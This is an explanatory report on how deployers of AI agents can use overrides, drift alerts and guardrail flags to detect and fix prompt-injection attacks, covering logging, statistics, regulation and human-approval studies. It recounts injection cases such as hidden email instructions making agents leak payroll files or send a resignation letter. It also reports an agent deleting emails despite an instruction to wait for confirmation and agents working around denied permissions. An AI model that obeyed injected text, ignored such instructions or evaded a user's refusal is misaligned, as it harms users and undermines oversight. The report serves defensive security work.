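# Using monitoring signals to improve the security of deployed AI systems

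## What monitoring signals are and how they can improve security

A monitoring signal is an event or statistic recorded from a deployed AI system that may carry information about the system's security. For example, a person might stop the system from sending a message, a statistical check might detect that this month's inputs differ from last month's, or a filter might mark an incoming document as a possible attack. None of these events proves that an attack took place, and some attacks produce no signal. Whoever runs the system has to work out which signals point to real attacks, how many attacks went undetected, and what changes would stop future attacks.

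Two parties usually share this work. The developer builds the model, which is the trained program at the core of the system, and the deployer uses it in a product or an organisation.

In a hypothetical company, staff use an assistant built on a large language model. The assistant reads their email and uses tools to search files, book meetings and send messages. It takes 1,000,000 actions a month, and one in 10,000 exposes it to a real attack, so it faces 100 attacks a month. The company does not know the attack rate. These figures are invented, but this kind of arrangement is fairly common. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* cites a survey by the security firm Menlo in which 36% of consumers had given an AI agent (a system that takes actions as well as answering questions) access to their email.

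Attacks on the assistant can come from its user or from someone else. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to do what its rules forbid, as when an employee coaxes the assistant into helping with a fraud. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in content the model reads to turn it from the user's task, as when a stranger's email tells the assistant to forward tax documents. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) distinguishes the two by whose intent the attacker works against, the model designer's in a jailbreak and the user's in a prompt injection. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda has found phishing emails in circulation that were written to manipulate both the human recipient and the recipient's AI assistant.

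### Why testing before release cannot settle the question

Developers test their models against these attacks before release, and the results have been improving. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes prompt-injection benchmark results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. An attacker with a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, down from 0.5% with Opus 4.8.

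A rate like that applies only to the attacks tested, and attackers change their methods. Nasr and colleagues tailored attacks to each of 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Against most of the 12, the tailored attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites a separate group that bypassed all eight prompt-injection defences it tried. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers a lot of computing power, so their figure describes a worst case rather than what an ordinary phisher would achieve. But real attackers also adapt. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), early injections were blunt commands planted on a web page, while the most effective recent ones resemble social engineering, with a plausible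 business pretext and a tone to match.

The way people use a system can also change, even with no attacker involved. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, tested an agent called OpenClaw on a low-stakes inbox, where it performed well for weeks. She then connected it to a larger, real inbox. According to TechBriefly (2026), the agent deleted more than 200 emails despite an instruction to wait for confirmation before doing anything, a failure that the weeks of testing had not revealed.

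The third difficulty is that a language model can respond differently to the same input. OpenAI describes an injected email that worked in 50% of trials with the same user request, so a tester who tried it once would have had an even chance of missing the vulnerability. Rarer failures are even harder to find by testing, but an attacker can keep trying. The 0.2% success rate against Opus 5 rose to 2.0% when the attacker had 15 attempts. With the same number of attempts, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 20.0% of the time.

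*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. They succeeded 8,648 times and against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. At those rates, the company with the email assistant, which faces 100 attacks a month, would suffer between one successful attack every two months and eight or nine a month. Its actual rate may well differ, because contestants try harder than most criminals and the company's tools differ from those in the contest. The company would need records from its own system to narrow the range.

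### Overrides, drift alerts and flags

An override is a person's decision to reject, stop, reverse or replace what an AI system did or proposed. Yue, for example, could not stop the agent from a phone and had to run to the computer to halt it by hand. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) treats the event as a malfunction and describes no sign of an attack. But an emergency stop would look much the same in the log whether it followed a malfunction or a prompt injection. The absence of overrides is also weak evidence, because people who approve many requests in a day tend to stop reading them.

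Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. A drift alert is a warning that recent data differ from a reference period by more than a set threshold. IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks* describes a change that could trigger one. In May 2026, the email security company Sublime Security wrote about phishing messages that contained long, harmless text, such as a newsletter or a whole romance novel, in type too small for a person to see. The senders apparently hoped that this text would persuade an AI filter to let the message through. An engineer at the company had counted a few dozen cases in one week and had not seen the trick succeed. A drift detector that tracked the length of incoming emails might pick up such a campaign if it watched the longest messages, because a few dozen outliers hardly change an average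 over hundreds of thousands of emails.

A detector is any rule, model or person that marks an input, output or action as suspect, and each such mark is a flag. Many flags come from guardrails, which are detectors separate from the main model that screen its inputs or outputs and can block them. The timing of a flag matters, as a test by the security firm Salt Labs shows. The researchers sent an email with a hidden instruction to Manus, an AI agent connected to a Gmail account. The agent had begun to follow the instruction when a security mechanism interrupted it, and it told the user that the email was malicious. The researchers then disguised the instruction, and this time, TechRadar reports, the warning came only after the agent had run the hidden code. The flaw can no longer be exploited. A monthly count of flags would have counted the two warnings equally, even though the security mechanism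 stopped only the first attack.

A guardrail's position also affects which attacks it flags. OpenAI reports that filters on incoming text usually miss fully developed injections, because detecting one is much like detecting a lie without the context needed to check it. Flags from an input filter will therefore over-represent crude attacks. OpenAI also uses a guardrail that acts when ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. It either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. If the user refuses, that counts as an override, so a single attack can produce both a guardrail flag and an override.

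### What a count of flags leaves out

For the email assistant, every action in a month falls into one of four cells. The letters stand for counts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attack | *a* (caught) | *b* (missed) | 100 |
| Harmless | *c* (false alarm) | *d* (correctly left alone) | 999,900 |
| Total | *a + c* | *b + d* | 1,000,000 |

Four measures follow from the table:

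- Sensitivity is the share of real attacks that the detector flags, *a* / (*a + b*).
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, *c* / (*c + d*).
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are real attacks, *a* / (*a + c*).
- Prevalence is the share of all items that are real attacks, flagged or not. Here it is 100 / 1,000,000, or 0.01%.

People easily confuse a detector's sensitivity (the share of attacks it flags) with its precision (the share of its flags that are attacks), but a detector can do well on one and badly on the other. If there are 9,999 harmless actions for every attack, even a low false positive rate can produce far more false flags than true ones.

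The company's dashboard shows only the bottom row. If the number of flags doubles between March and April, attacks may have doubled, but a supplier may instead have adopted an invoice format that the filter tends to flag, or an engineer may have lowered the filter's threshold. A fall in flags may mean that attackers have given up or that they have learned to get past the filter. The company needs ground truth to separate *a* from *c* and to learn anything about *b*. Ground truth is the correct label of an item, established independently of the detector being evaluated.

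### What practitioners say about monitoring

Organisations have few tested methods for getting those numbers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, draws on workshops with practitioners and a literature review. The institute's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 experts from federal agencies, one with 26 outside experts, and one with 157 participants from the institute's AI Consortium. About 200 of the participants came from outside government. The staff also reviewed 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted statements from the workshops and papers by theme.

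The sorting produced six categories of monitoring. Functionality monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended, and operational monitoring checks whether its infrastructure delivers a steady service. Human factors monitoring covers how people and the system interact. Security monitoring covers attacks and misuse, compliance monitoring covers laws and rules, and large-scale impacts monitoring covers broad effects on human flourishing. Across all six, Rao and colleagues found agreement that monitoring is necessary, but best practices, validated methods and even a common vocabulary were still "nascent".

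This is a survey of opinion, which the organisers compiled from notes rather than recordings. It shows what practitioners find difficult but does not measure how often monitoring fails. The literature search ended in June 2025, before the OpenClaw and Manus cases. Still, people from agencies, model developers and deployers all reported that they lack trusted methods, so a company should be slow to assume that a tool it has bought includes one.

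Sorting signals into these categories could keep security teams from seeing some that are relevant to them. Rao and colleagues list the detection of drift under functionality. They put feedback between people and AI systems, which is where overrides belong, under human factors. The only barrier they list as specific to security is the difficulty of detecting deceptive behaviour by the AI system. They acknowledge that the categories overlap, but organisations often divide work along similar lines. In the email company, a drift alert would go to the team that maintains the model, and a cancelled message would go to the team that designs the product. The security team would receive the flags but might never hear about the drift alert or the cancelled message.

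### From a signal to a released fix

Suppose a hidden instruction in an email leads the assistant to draft a message sending a payroll file to an outside address, and an employee presses "cancel". The company must complete seven steps before it can use that click to make the assistant safer, and it can lose track of the incident at any of them.

1. Record the event. The company needs the click together with the email, the assistant's output and the attempted tool call. These often sit in separate systems, and workshop participants told Rao and colleagues of the trouble they have with logs scattered across distributed infrastructure. Without the email, all that remains is a click.

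2. Interpret it. An analyst lists what could have caused the cancellation: an attack, a mistake by the assistant, a change of mind. Asking the employee helps less than one might hope. One workshop participant remarked that people ignore automatic feedback forms unless they are unhappy. An analyst in a hurry files the case as user error.

3. Confirm it. Somebody reads the full email, hidden text included, and replays it against an isolated copy of the assistant. Ground truth of this kind is slow and expensive to get. Replays can also mislead: an attack that works half the time will fail three times running in one case out of eight, and the reviewer may then dismiss a real attack.

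4. Estimate what the signals missed. The employee caught this message, and others may have let similar ones go. The company can draw an audit sample, a random selection from all traffic, including traffic that nothing flagged, and review it carefully. With one attack in 10,000 actions, a sample of 1,000 will contain no attack about nine times in ten, so a clean sample easily passes for good news.

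5. Fix the weakness. The company might adjust a guardrail or take away the assistant's power to send files outside the company. Retraining the model is usually up to the developer. Participants in the workshops said that it was often unclear what the plan was once someone had found an anomaly, and asked who could act on it. A confirmed attack can sit in a queue for want of an owner, or lead to a fix that blocks that one email's wording and nothing else.

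6. Test the fix. The test needs a held-out set, meaning cases kept from the people who built the fix, as well as ordinary work that the fix must leave alone. If the builders have seen the test cases, a good score may show only that they patched those cases.

7. Release it and go on recording. A new version changes how the assistant behaves, and with it the normal pattern against which drift detectors compare. One workshop participant asked how a tighter loop between monitoring and intervention affects the monitoring of drift; Rao and colleagues list the question without an answer.

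OpenAI already runs a version of this loop, though it starts from attacks the company finds itself. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that the company trained to search for injections against its browser agent. In one case the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the chief executive a resignation letter on the user's behalf. OpenAI trained the agent against the attacks it had found, strengthened the safeguards around it and released the new version to all users of the browser. OpenAI can also feed techniques seen in real attacks into the same loop. The post gives no success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders cannot tell how much safer it made the agent. OpenAI expects attackers to keep adapting,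 and calls prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

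## Deciding what to record and who should receive it

The employee's click on "cancel" in the payroll case is useful only if the company has decided in advance what to store with it, because nobody can reconstruct most of the details a month later.

### The event record

The event record is the set of fields the company stores for each action the assistant takes. Here is one for the payroll case, with invented values.

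| Field | Payroll case | Reason for storing it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier and position | Action 4 of 6 in one request | Joins entries from separate systems and preserves their order |
| Input and its source | Full email, hidden text included, from an outside sender | Allows a replay, and separates the user's words from a stranger's |
| Tool call | "Send message", with recipient and attachment; not carried out | Shows what the assistant attempted and whether it happened |
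| Detector score and verdict | Score 0.74, threshold 0.80, no flag | Lets analysts try another threshold on past events |
| Versions | Model, guardrail and policy in force | Separates changes in the system from changes in the attacks |
| Person's decision and time taken | Cancelled after 9 seconds | Gives some idea of how closely the person looked |
| Later outcome | Analyst confirmed an injection two days later | Supplies ground truth |
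| Why the record exists | Override; the company keeps all of these | Corrects for keeping some kinds of event more often than others |

A log can easily lose the source of each input, because a language model receives the employee's request and the stranger's email as one stretch of text. If the log stores them that way, an analyst may be unable to tell a jailbreak from a prompt injection. The order of actions matters too, because without it an analyst can't tell whether a warning came in time. In the Manus test, the first warning came in time but the second did not.

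Scores are worth keeping because thresholds change. If the company considers lowering its threshold from 0.80 to 0.70, it can use the stored scores to count how many of last month's actions would have crossed the new threshold. If it had stored only verdicts, it would have to rerun the guardrail on the whole month's actions.

"Policy" here covers the model's written instructions, the tools it may use and the thresholds in force, all of which an engineer can change quickly. For software the company hosts, a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file) identifies the exact version. The training chapter *Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems* recommends using hashes to check the integrity of deployed models and keeping a registry of versions so that an earlier one can be restored. A model hosted by its developer is harder to identify, since the developer may update it under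 the same name, but the deployer can store whatever version identifier the developer returns, along with the date.

Analysts often learn the outcome last, sometimes weeks after the event. They should add it to the record without overwriting anything, so that a first label of "user error" remains next to the later "confirmed injection". Keeping earlier entries also makes tampering easier to spot.

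### Why flags rose by half in April

Suppose the guardrail raised 5,000 flags in March and 7,500 in April. A manager who sees only those totals will probably conclude that attacks rose by 50%. The fuller record, again with invented numbers, is below.

| Period | Guardrail | All actions | Flags | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Version 7 | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 0.50% |
| 1–12 April | Version 7 | 500,000 | 2,500 | 0.50% |
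| 13–30 April | Version 8 | 750,000 | 5,000 | 0.67% |

The assistant took 250,000 more actions in April than in March. At March's flag rate, that growth accounts for 1,250 of the 2,500 additional flags. The other 1,250 all came after the company switched to version 8. The company needs the count of all actions to separate growth in use from a change in the flag rate, and the version number to identify 13 April as the date to investigate.

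The switch to the new guardrail may not have caused the rise in flags, because a phishing campaign could have begun in the same week. If the company stored the inputs, it can run version 7 on all those from 13 to 30 April. About 3,750 flags would mean that the new guardrail accounts for the rise, while about 5,000 would point to a change in the inputs. Even if the new guardrail accounts for the rise, someone has to read the extra flagged inputs to find out whether they are false alarms or attacks that version 7 missed.

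Counting all actions takes almost no resources. An hourly tally by tool, input source and version doesn't contain anyone's email, so the company can keep it for years.

### How much to keep, where and for how long

Full logs make investigation easiest, but they amount to a second copy of the company's correspondence. A small random sample is cheaper and less intrusive, but it misses nearly all attacks. With 100 attacks a month, a 1% sample would contain an average of one a month, and none in more than a third of months.

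A mixture of brief and full records works better than either alone. The company can store the short fields (versions, scores, tool name, decision) for every action, and keep full content for flagged actions, overrides, risky tool calls such as those that send files out, and a random audit sample of everything else.

However, keeping a larger share of flagged actions than of unflagged ones distorts any later count. Suppose the company keeps all 5,000 flagged actions from March and 1% of the other 995,000. About a third of the 14,950 stored records are then flagged, although the true rate was 0.5%. An analyst will badly overstate the flag rate unless they know the sampling rates and count each unflagged record as 100 actions.

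Retention time limits how far back the company can look when it learns of a new attack. When Sublime Security wrote in May 2026 about phishing emails padded with invisible text, a company that kept content for 30 days could have searched back into April but not January. But longer retention gives a thief more to steal, and EU data protection law forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires. A reasonable compromise is to delete ordinary content after some weeks, keep the short fields for longer, and turn confirmed attacks into test cases with the personal details replaced.

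The company also has to decide where to store the logs. The mail server, the assistant, the guardrail and the approval screen usually each write their own. Clocks on separate machines disagree slightly, and Rao and colleagues cite research on a more fundamental problem, which is that communication delays prevent anyone from capturing the state of every agent in a large distributed system at one instant. A shared identifier and a running number for each request are therefore more reliable than timestamps for putting events in order. Keeping all the logs in one central store makes them easy to join but concentrates the risk. The company could instead centralise the short fields and leave email content in the mail system, with a protected copy of anything suspicious in case someone deletes the original.

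None of this captures what staff do outside the approved assistant. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that employees who have an approved assistant may still use a personal account for some queries, which leaves the company with no log of them.

Privacy safeguards can also destroy evidence. Software that removes addresses from the payroll email removes the attacker's address as well as the employee's. One solution is to replace each address with a code computed using a secret key. The same sender always gets the same code, so an analyst can see that one stranger wrote to forty employees without seeing anyone's address. The records are still personal data. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and activity details can reveal a user's identity even when the identifier does not.

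The time an employee takes to approve something is also personal data, and staff who suspect that managers will use it to rate them have a reason to slow down just to appear careful. *Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems* advises telling users when a system logs or reuses their data, and restricting access to stored inputs. Logging who opens each record would also help.

### What aggregated analysis gives up

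Developers face the same conflict over millions of conversations, which no team could read even if users agreed. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes the system that Anthropic built for this purpose. A language model first answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, with instructions to leave out private details. Software then converts the answers into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are closer together when the answers have similar meanings, and groups nearby answers into clusters. The system discards any cluster with too few accounts or conversations. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining cluster, and a final model removes summaries that still contain private information. Analysts see only the resulting clusters, not the conversations.

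Clio assigned 94% of 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics to the right category. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the finished clusters. However, Clio's privacy layers offer no mathematical guarantee. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed on a local copy of Clio that someone who plants conversations in the data can make the summaries leak another user's private details.

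For security work, the bigger problem is losing rare events. If the minimum cluster size were 50, a campaign of 30 injected emails would be dropped before any analyst saw it. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, and that it cannot establish what a user intended or prove that a harmful pattern is absent.

Clio can find patterns that no single record contains. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude, Anthropic's model, for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No individual conversation broke the rules, but the cluster led Anthropic to a network of automated accounts, which it removed. Tamkin and colleagues also compared Clio's clusters with the flags from Anthropic's safety classifiers and found that the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text and wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs.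 They judged these errors against a concern score from another Claude model, so the comparison is more useful for suggesting where to look for errors than for measuring error rates.

When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and staff can trace results back to individual accounts. A small group of authorised employees has access, and people review cases before the company acts against an account. Other deployers will probably also need to give most staff aggregate views and a few investigators identifiable records.

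Outside researchers receive even less information. Anthropic (2026) let three research groups run their own studies through the tool, which it now calls Anthropic Insights, on roughly 250,000 conversations each. The researchers wrote the questions and received only categories and percentages. Anthropic found that badly worded questions could produce misleading categories, and that these errors were hard to catch because no one could read the underlying conversations. It also altered or removed categories that described how users got around its safeguards. This was a sensible precaution, but another company's security team would learn the most from those categories.

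### What the deployer and the developer each see

In the payroll case, the deployer knows that the employee cancelled, how long that took, and whether any file leaked. It can change the guardrail and the assistant's permissions and instructions, but it sees only its own traffic.

The developer can retrain the model, and it may receive requests from thousands of deployers. If the same hidden instruction turns up at fifty of them, only the developer can notice. But the developer sees just the request and the model's reply. In the payroll case, the reply was a call to the "send message" tool, which the employee then cancelled in the deployer's software. An attack that the employee stopped therefore looks the same to the developer as one that succeeded. Some contracts also forbid the developer to retain anything. According to the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic assessment of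 developers' openness quoted by Rao and colleagues, developers do not know how people use their models unless a deployer monitors that use or hears about it from a customer, and passes the information on.

A separate guardrail supplier may see scores and inputs but never learn which flags the deployer's analysts confirmed, so it cannot tell whether its product is getting better or worse.

Companies have good reasons for rarely sharing what they record. Rao and colleagues cite work on the legal obstacles. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot lawfully share without consent, and privacy promises to business customers may rule out sharing altogether. Workshop participants also pointed to weak incentives, since a company that reports an attack exposes its own failure, perhaps to a court, while much of the benefit goes to others.

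The deployer can avoid some of this by sending a reproduction instead of a log. The reproduction would contain the injected text, the definitions of the tools involved, the relevant versions, and the number of replays in which the attack worked. The deployer can replace real names and files with invented ones, but someone must then replay the cleaned-up version, since changing an attack's wording can stop it from working. A developer can do far more with an injection that succeeds in 6 of 10 replays than with a complaint that the assistant misbehaved. The developer should also warn deployers about attacks it has seen elsewhere and tell them when it changes the model. Ideally, both sides would write these arrangements into the contract before they need them.

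### Channels for sharing attacks and incidents

A deployer that wants to warn people beyond its own suppliers can report to several places but has little guidance on choosing among them. One workshop participant said it was still unclear where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to a traditional security vulnerability. Rao and colleagues also cite researchers who found no central body to receive reports of AI flaws and no infrastructure for a collective response to serious ones.

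Three public collections record AI incidents: the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, the AI Incident Database associated with the Partnership on AI, and the AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Each applies its own criteria, so their totals are not comparable. Participants complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Newspapers report an agent deleting a Meta director's email, but not an injection that an accountant quietly cancels. The collections are therefore useful for learning what kinds of failure occur, but a poor basis for estimating how often attacks happen. News stories also seldom include the exact input an engineer would need to reproduce an attack.

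If an attack still works, it is better to report it privately to the developer or the maker of the affected tool first, because a public description would help other attackers. The deployer can publish a general account once a fix is in place.

### Legal duties in December 2026

Under the EU's AI Act, most monitoring duties apply only to high-risk systems. These include AI used in employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. An ordinary email assistant is not high-risk, but one that filters job applications could be. Most duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name.

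The AI Omnibus, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed many of these duties. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, it delays the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the logging rules. Those rules require high-risk systems to record events automatically, and require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

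Articles 72 and 73, which cover post-market monitoring and serious-incident reporting, are outside Chapter III. The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) confirms that the deferral covers only that chapter, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists both articles as applicable since 2 August 2026 to AI in one group of regulated products. It is unclear how much the articles require today, because the rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed. The amended Article 111 also largely exempts systems that reach the market before Chapter III applies, unless their design later changes significantly. A provider could argue on either ground that it has nothing to report yet, but building a monitoring programme on that argument would be rash, since the exemption can end with the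 next major redesign.

Two US state laws set deadlines for developers of the most advanced models to report incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours. It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Duty | Who must comply | Applies from | Time limit |
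|---|---|---|---|
| EU logging | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products | Keep logs at least six months |
| EU post-market monitoring | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 August 2026, with the doubts above | Throughout the system's life |
| EU serious-incident reports | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 August 2026, with the doubts above | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for the most widespread cases or disruption of critical infrastructure |
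| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | January 2026 | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours |

Guidance lags behind the law. The European Commission published draft guidance on reporting serious incidents in September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025), but the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) found that the final version was still unpublished after the Omnibus had passed. Guidance on monitoring plans is due by 2 September 2027. Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk have a separate reporting duty, and the Commission published a template for it in November 2025.

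The General Data Protection Regulation is a more pressing law for the email company. If the payroll file had reached an outsider, the company would normally have had 72 hours from learning of the breach to notify the data protection authority. Proposed changes to the regulation were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case.

The AI Act may eventually help with the split between deployer and developer. The amended Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. That could include version histories and known failures. However, the duty starts only when Chapter III applies, and it does not require the provider to report confirmed attacks to the supplier. With some exceptions, the Omnibus also sends incident reports to the Commission's AI Office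 when one company built both the model and the system, so one office might notice similar failures in several products. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the draft guidance is meant to align reports with the OECD's incident monitor and common reporting framework, which would make them easier to compare.

Incident reports are still a weak source of security fixes. The EU requires them only for serious harm, such as a death, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental rights, so the cancelled payroll message would not be reported. Such near misses are probably far more common than disasters, and they reveal the same weaknesses. A provider may also have to file before it understands the cause, and the authority that receives the report may not pass the technical details to other companies vulnerable to the same attack. A deployer that confirms an injection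 should therefore send the developer its reproduction of the attack the same day and handle any statutory report separately.

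## Reading human approvals and overrides

As the payroll case showed, a click on "cancel" does not reveal the employee's reason. Approvals are just as ambiguous, because the log entry is the same whether the employee read the message carefully or clicked without looking.

### Why people reject, approve or never decide

| Entry in the log | Possible reason | What a reviewer can look for |
|---|---|---|
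| Rejected | Preference: the employee changed their mind | The employee later sent a different message, or none |
| Rejected | Error: the assistant chose the wrong file or recipient | The draft does not match the request |
| Rejected | Suspected attack | The assistant had just read instructions from an outsider |
| Rejected | Habit: the employee always refuses this kind of request | A long run of identical decisions |
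| Approved | Agreement | The action matches the request, and the employee had time to read it |
| Approved | Inattention | A click within a second, late in a long run of prompts |
| No decision | No chance to intervene | A setting skipped the prompt, or the action ran before the warning |

The last row is easy to forget because a decision log has no entry for a decision that nobody made. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging people's files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information to judge the request. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it also approves whatever code the script contains.

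Even an attentive person may be unable to judge a request, because it can leave out relevant information, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out. Suppose the email assistant asks to copy a payroll file into a shared folder. The request looks harmless unless the employee knows that an earlier step opened the folder to outsiders. The same paper cites work showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one the software carries out. The company should therefore record both what the approval screen displayed and what the software did.

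Rejection counts can also be misleading. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, agents try to find another route after a user denies a permission. That is often useful, but if the user objected to the whole idea, the agent may keep pursuing it another way. One objection can then produce several rejections, or one rejection followed by approval of a different action with the same result. Grouping decisions by the original request avoids counting the same objection more than once or missing that the agent got around it. According to the study, repeated approval should not be treated as growing trust, since it may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver.

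### Approval habits in Claude Code

Some of the best data on approvals come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which long asked permission by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

A 97% approval rate does not prove that people are careless, because an attentive user should approve nearly all prompts if 999 in 1,000 are harmless. Anthropic accepts that most are probably routine. The 39% figure for plans suggests that users push back when they have something substantial to read. But users probably reject plans mostly because they want the work done differently, so the figure is better evidence of engagement than of vigilance about security.

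Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any shell command, while another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which can run almost any code. About 62% had used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

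The 97% therefore covers only the prompts that people still saw. If users turn off routine prompts, the remaining ones will be riskier on average, and the approval rate may fall even though nobody has become more careful. An email company that lets staff choose "always allow" would have the same problem, so it should record how many actions skipped the prompt.

Few rejections can also mean that a person is supervising in another way. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) interprets this as a change in the form of oversight. Those interruptions are also overrides, and a log that covers only responses to approval prompts would miss them.

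### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Measuring how well people catch dangerous actions requires knowing which actions are dangerous. Anthropic arranged this in a coding study, for which it hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm. The testers worked in a purpose-built test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of its original text, and the research firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

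Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a classifier (here, a language model) decides whether to allow or block an action instead of a human approver. The testers rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic reports both totals and the number of commands that only one side caught. The other figures in this table are calculated from those by subtraction.

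| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands the classifier allowed, or about 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Having a person check everything the classifier allowed would have raised the combined detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

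Testers also rejected fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue, the tendency to stop examining requests after approving many of them, would explain this decline. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical guardrails, one that refers five actions a day to a person and one that refers five hundred. The second may show the reviewer more attacks but stop fewer, because the reviewer has started approving requests without reading them.

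However, fatigue may not explain the entire decline. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If it did not, people who click quickly may be over-represented among those who had already answered 50 prompts.

With more than a thousand testers, the sampling error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points either way. The larger doubt is whether the result applies elsewhere. Hired testers had none of their own code or data at stake, which probably made them less careful than an accountant handling the company's payroll. On the other hand, they knew someone was evaluating them, and the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a real attacker would try to make a request look ordinary. It is hard to say which effect is larger. The results also don't include how often testers rejected harmless commands, which one needs to know to compare two detectors.

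Anthropic was also studying its own product, and it published the results while making that product the default. Its comparison of flagged production sessions favoured auto mode too, but an independent replication would be stronger evidence than more results from the same company. For now, the 13.6% figure is a reasonable basis for caution about routine prompts, but a poor estimate for any particular workplace. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

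### Why the number of rejections barely tracks danger

Suppose the email company shows its staff 10,000 prompts in a month. Ten are dangerous, and staff reject 300 in total, which matches the 3% rejection rate in Claude Code. If staff catch danger as often as Anthropic's testers did, the expected number of dangerous prompts among the rejections is

10 × 0.136 = 1.36.

So one or two of the 300 rejections concern a real danger, and the rest come from changed minds, mistakes and habit. In almost a quarter of such months, staff would catch none of the ten real dangers.

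If the number of dangerous prompts doubled to 20 while the total stayed at 10,000, staff would reject 2.7 dangerous prompts on average instead of 1.4. They would also reject slightly fewer harmless prompts, because there would be ten fewer of them. The expected number of rejections would rise from 300 to about 301.

Chance produces much larger changes than that. If each rejection is independent of the others, the standard deviation of the monthly total is

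√(10,000 × 0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 17.

Totals of 283 or 317 would therefore be unremarkable, and nobody could notice a change of one. Dangerous prompts would have to increase from 10 to more than 300 before the expected total rose by two standard deviations. Real totals probably vary even more, because one confusing update to the assistant can lead hundreds of people to reject the same thing.

The number of rejections also depends on how closely staff are paying attention. After a security briefing, they might reject 400 prompts instead of 300, even if the number of attacks hasn't changed.

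### Turning denied actions into a test set

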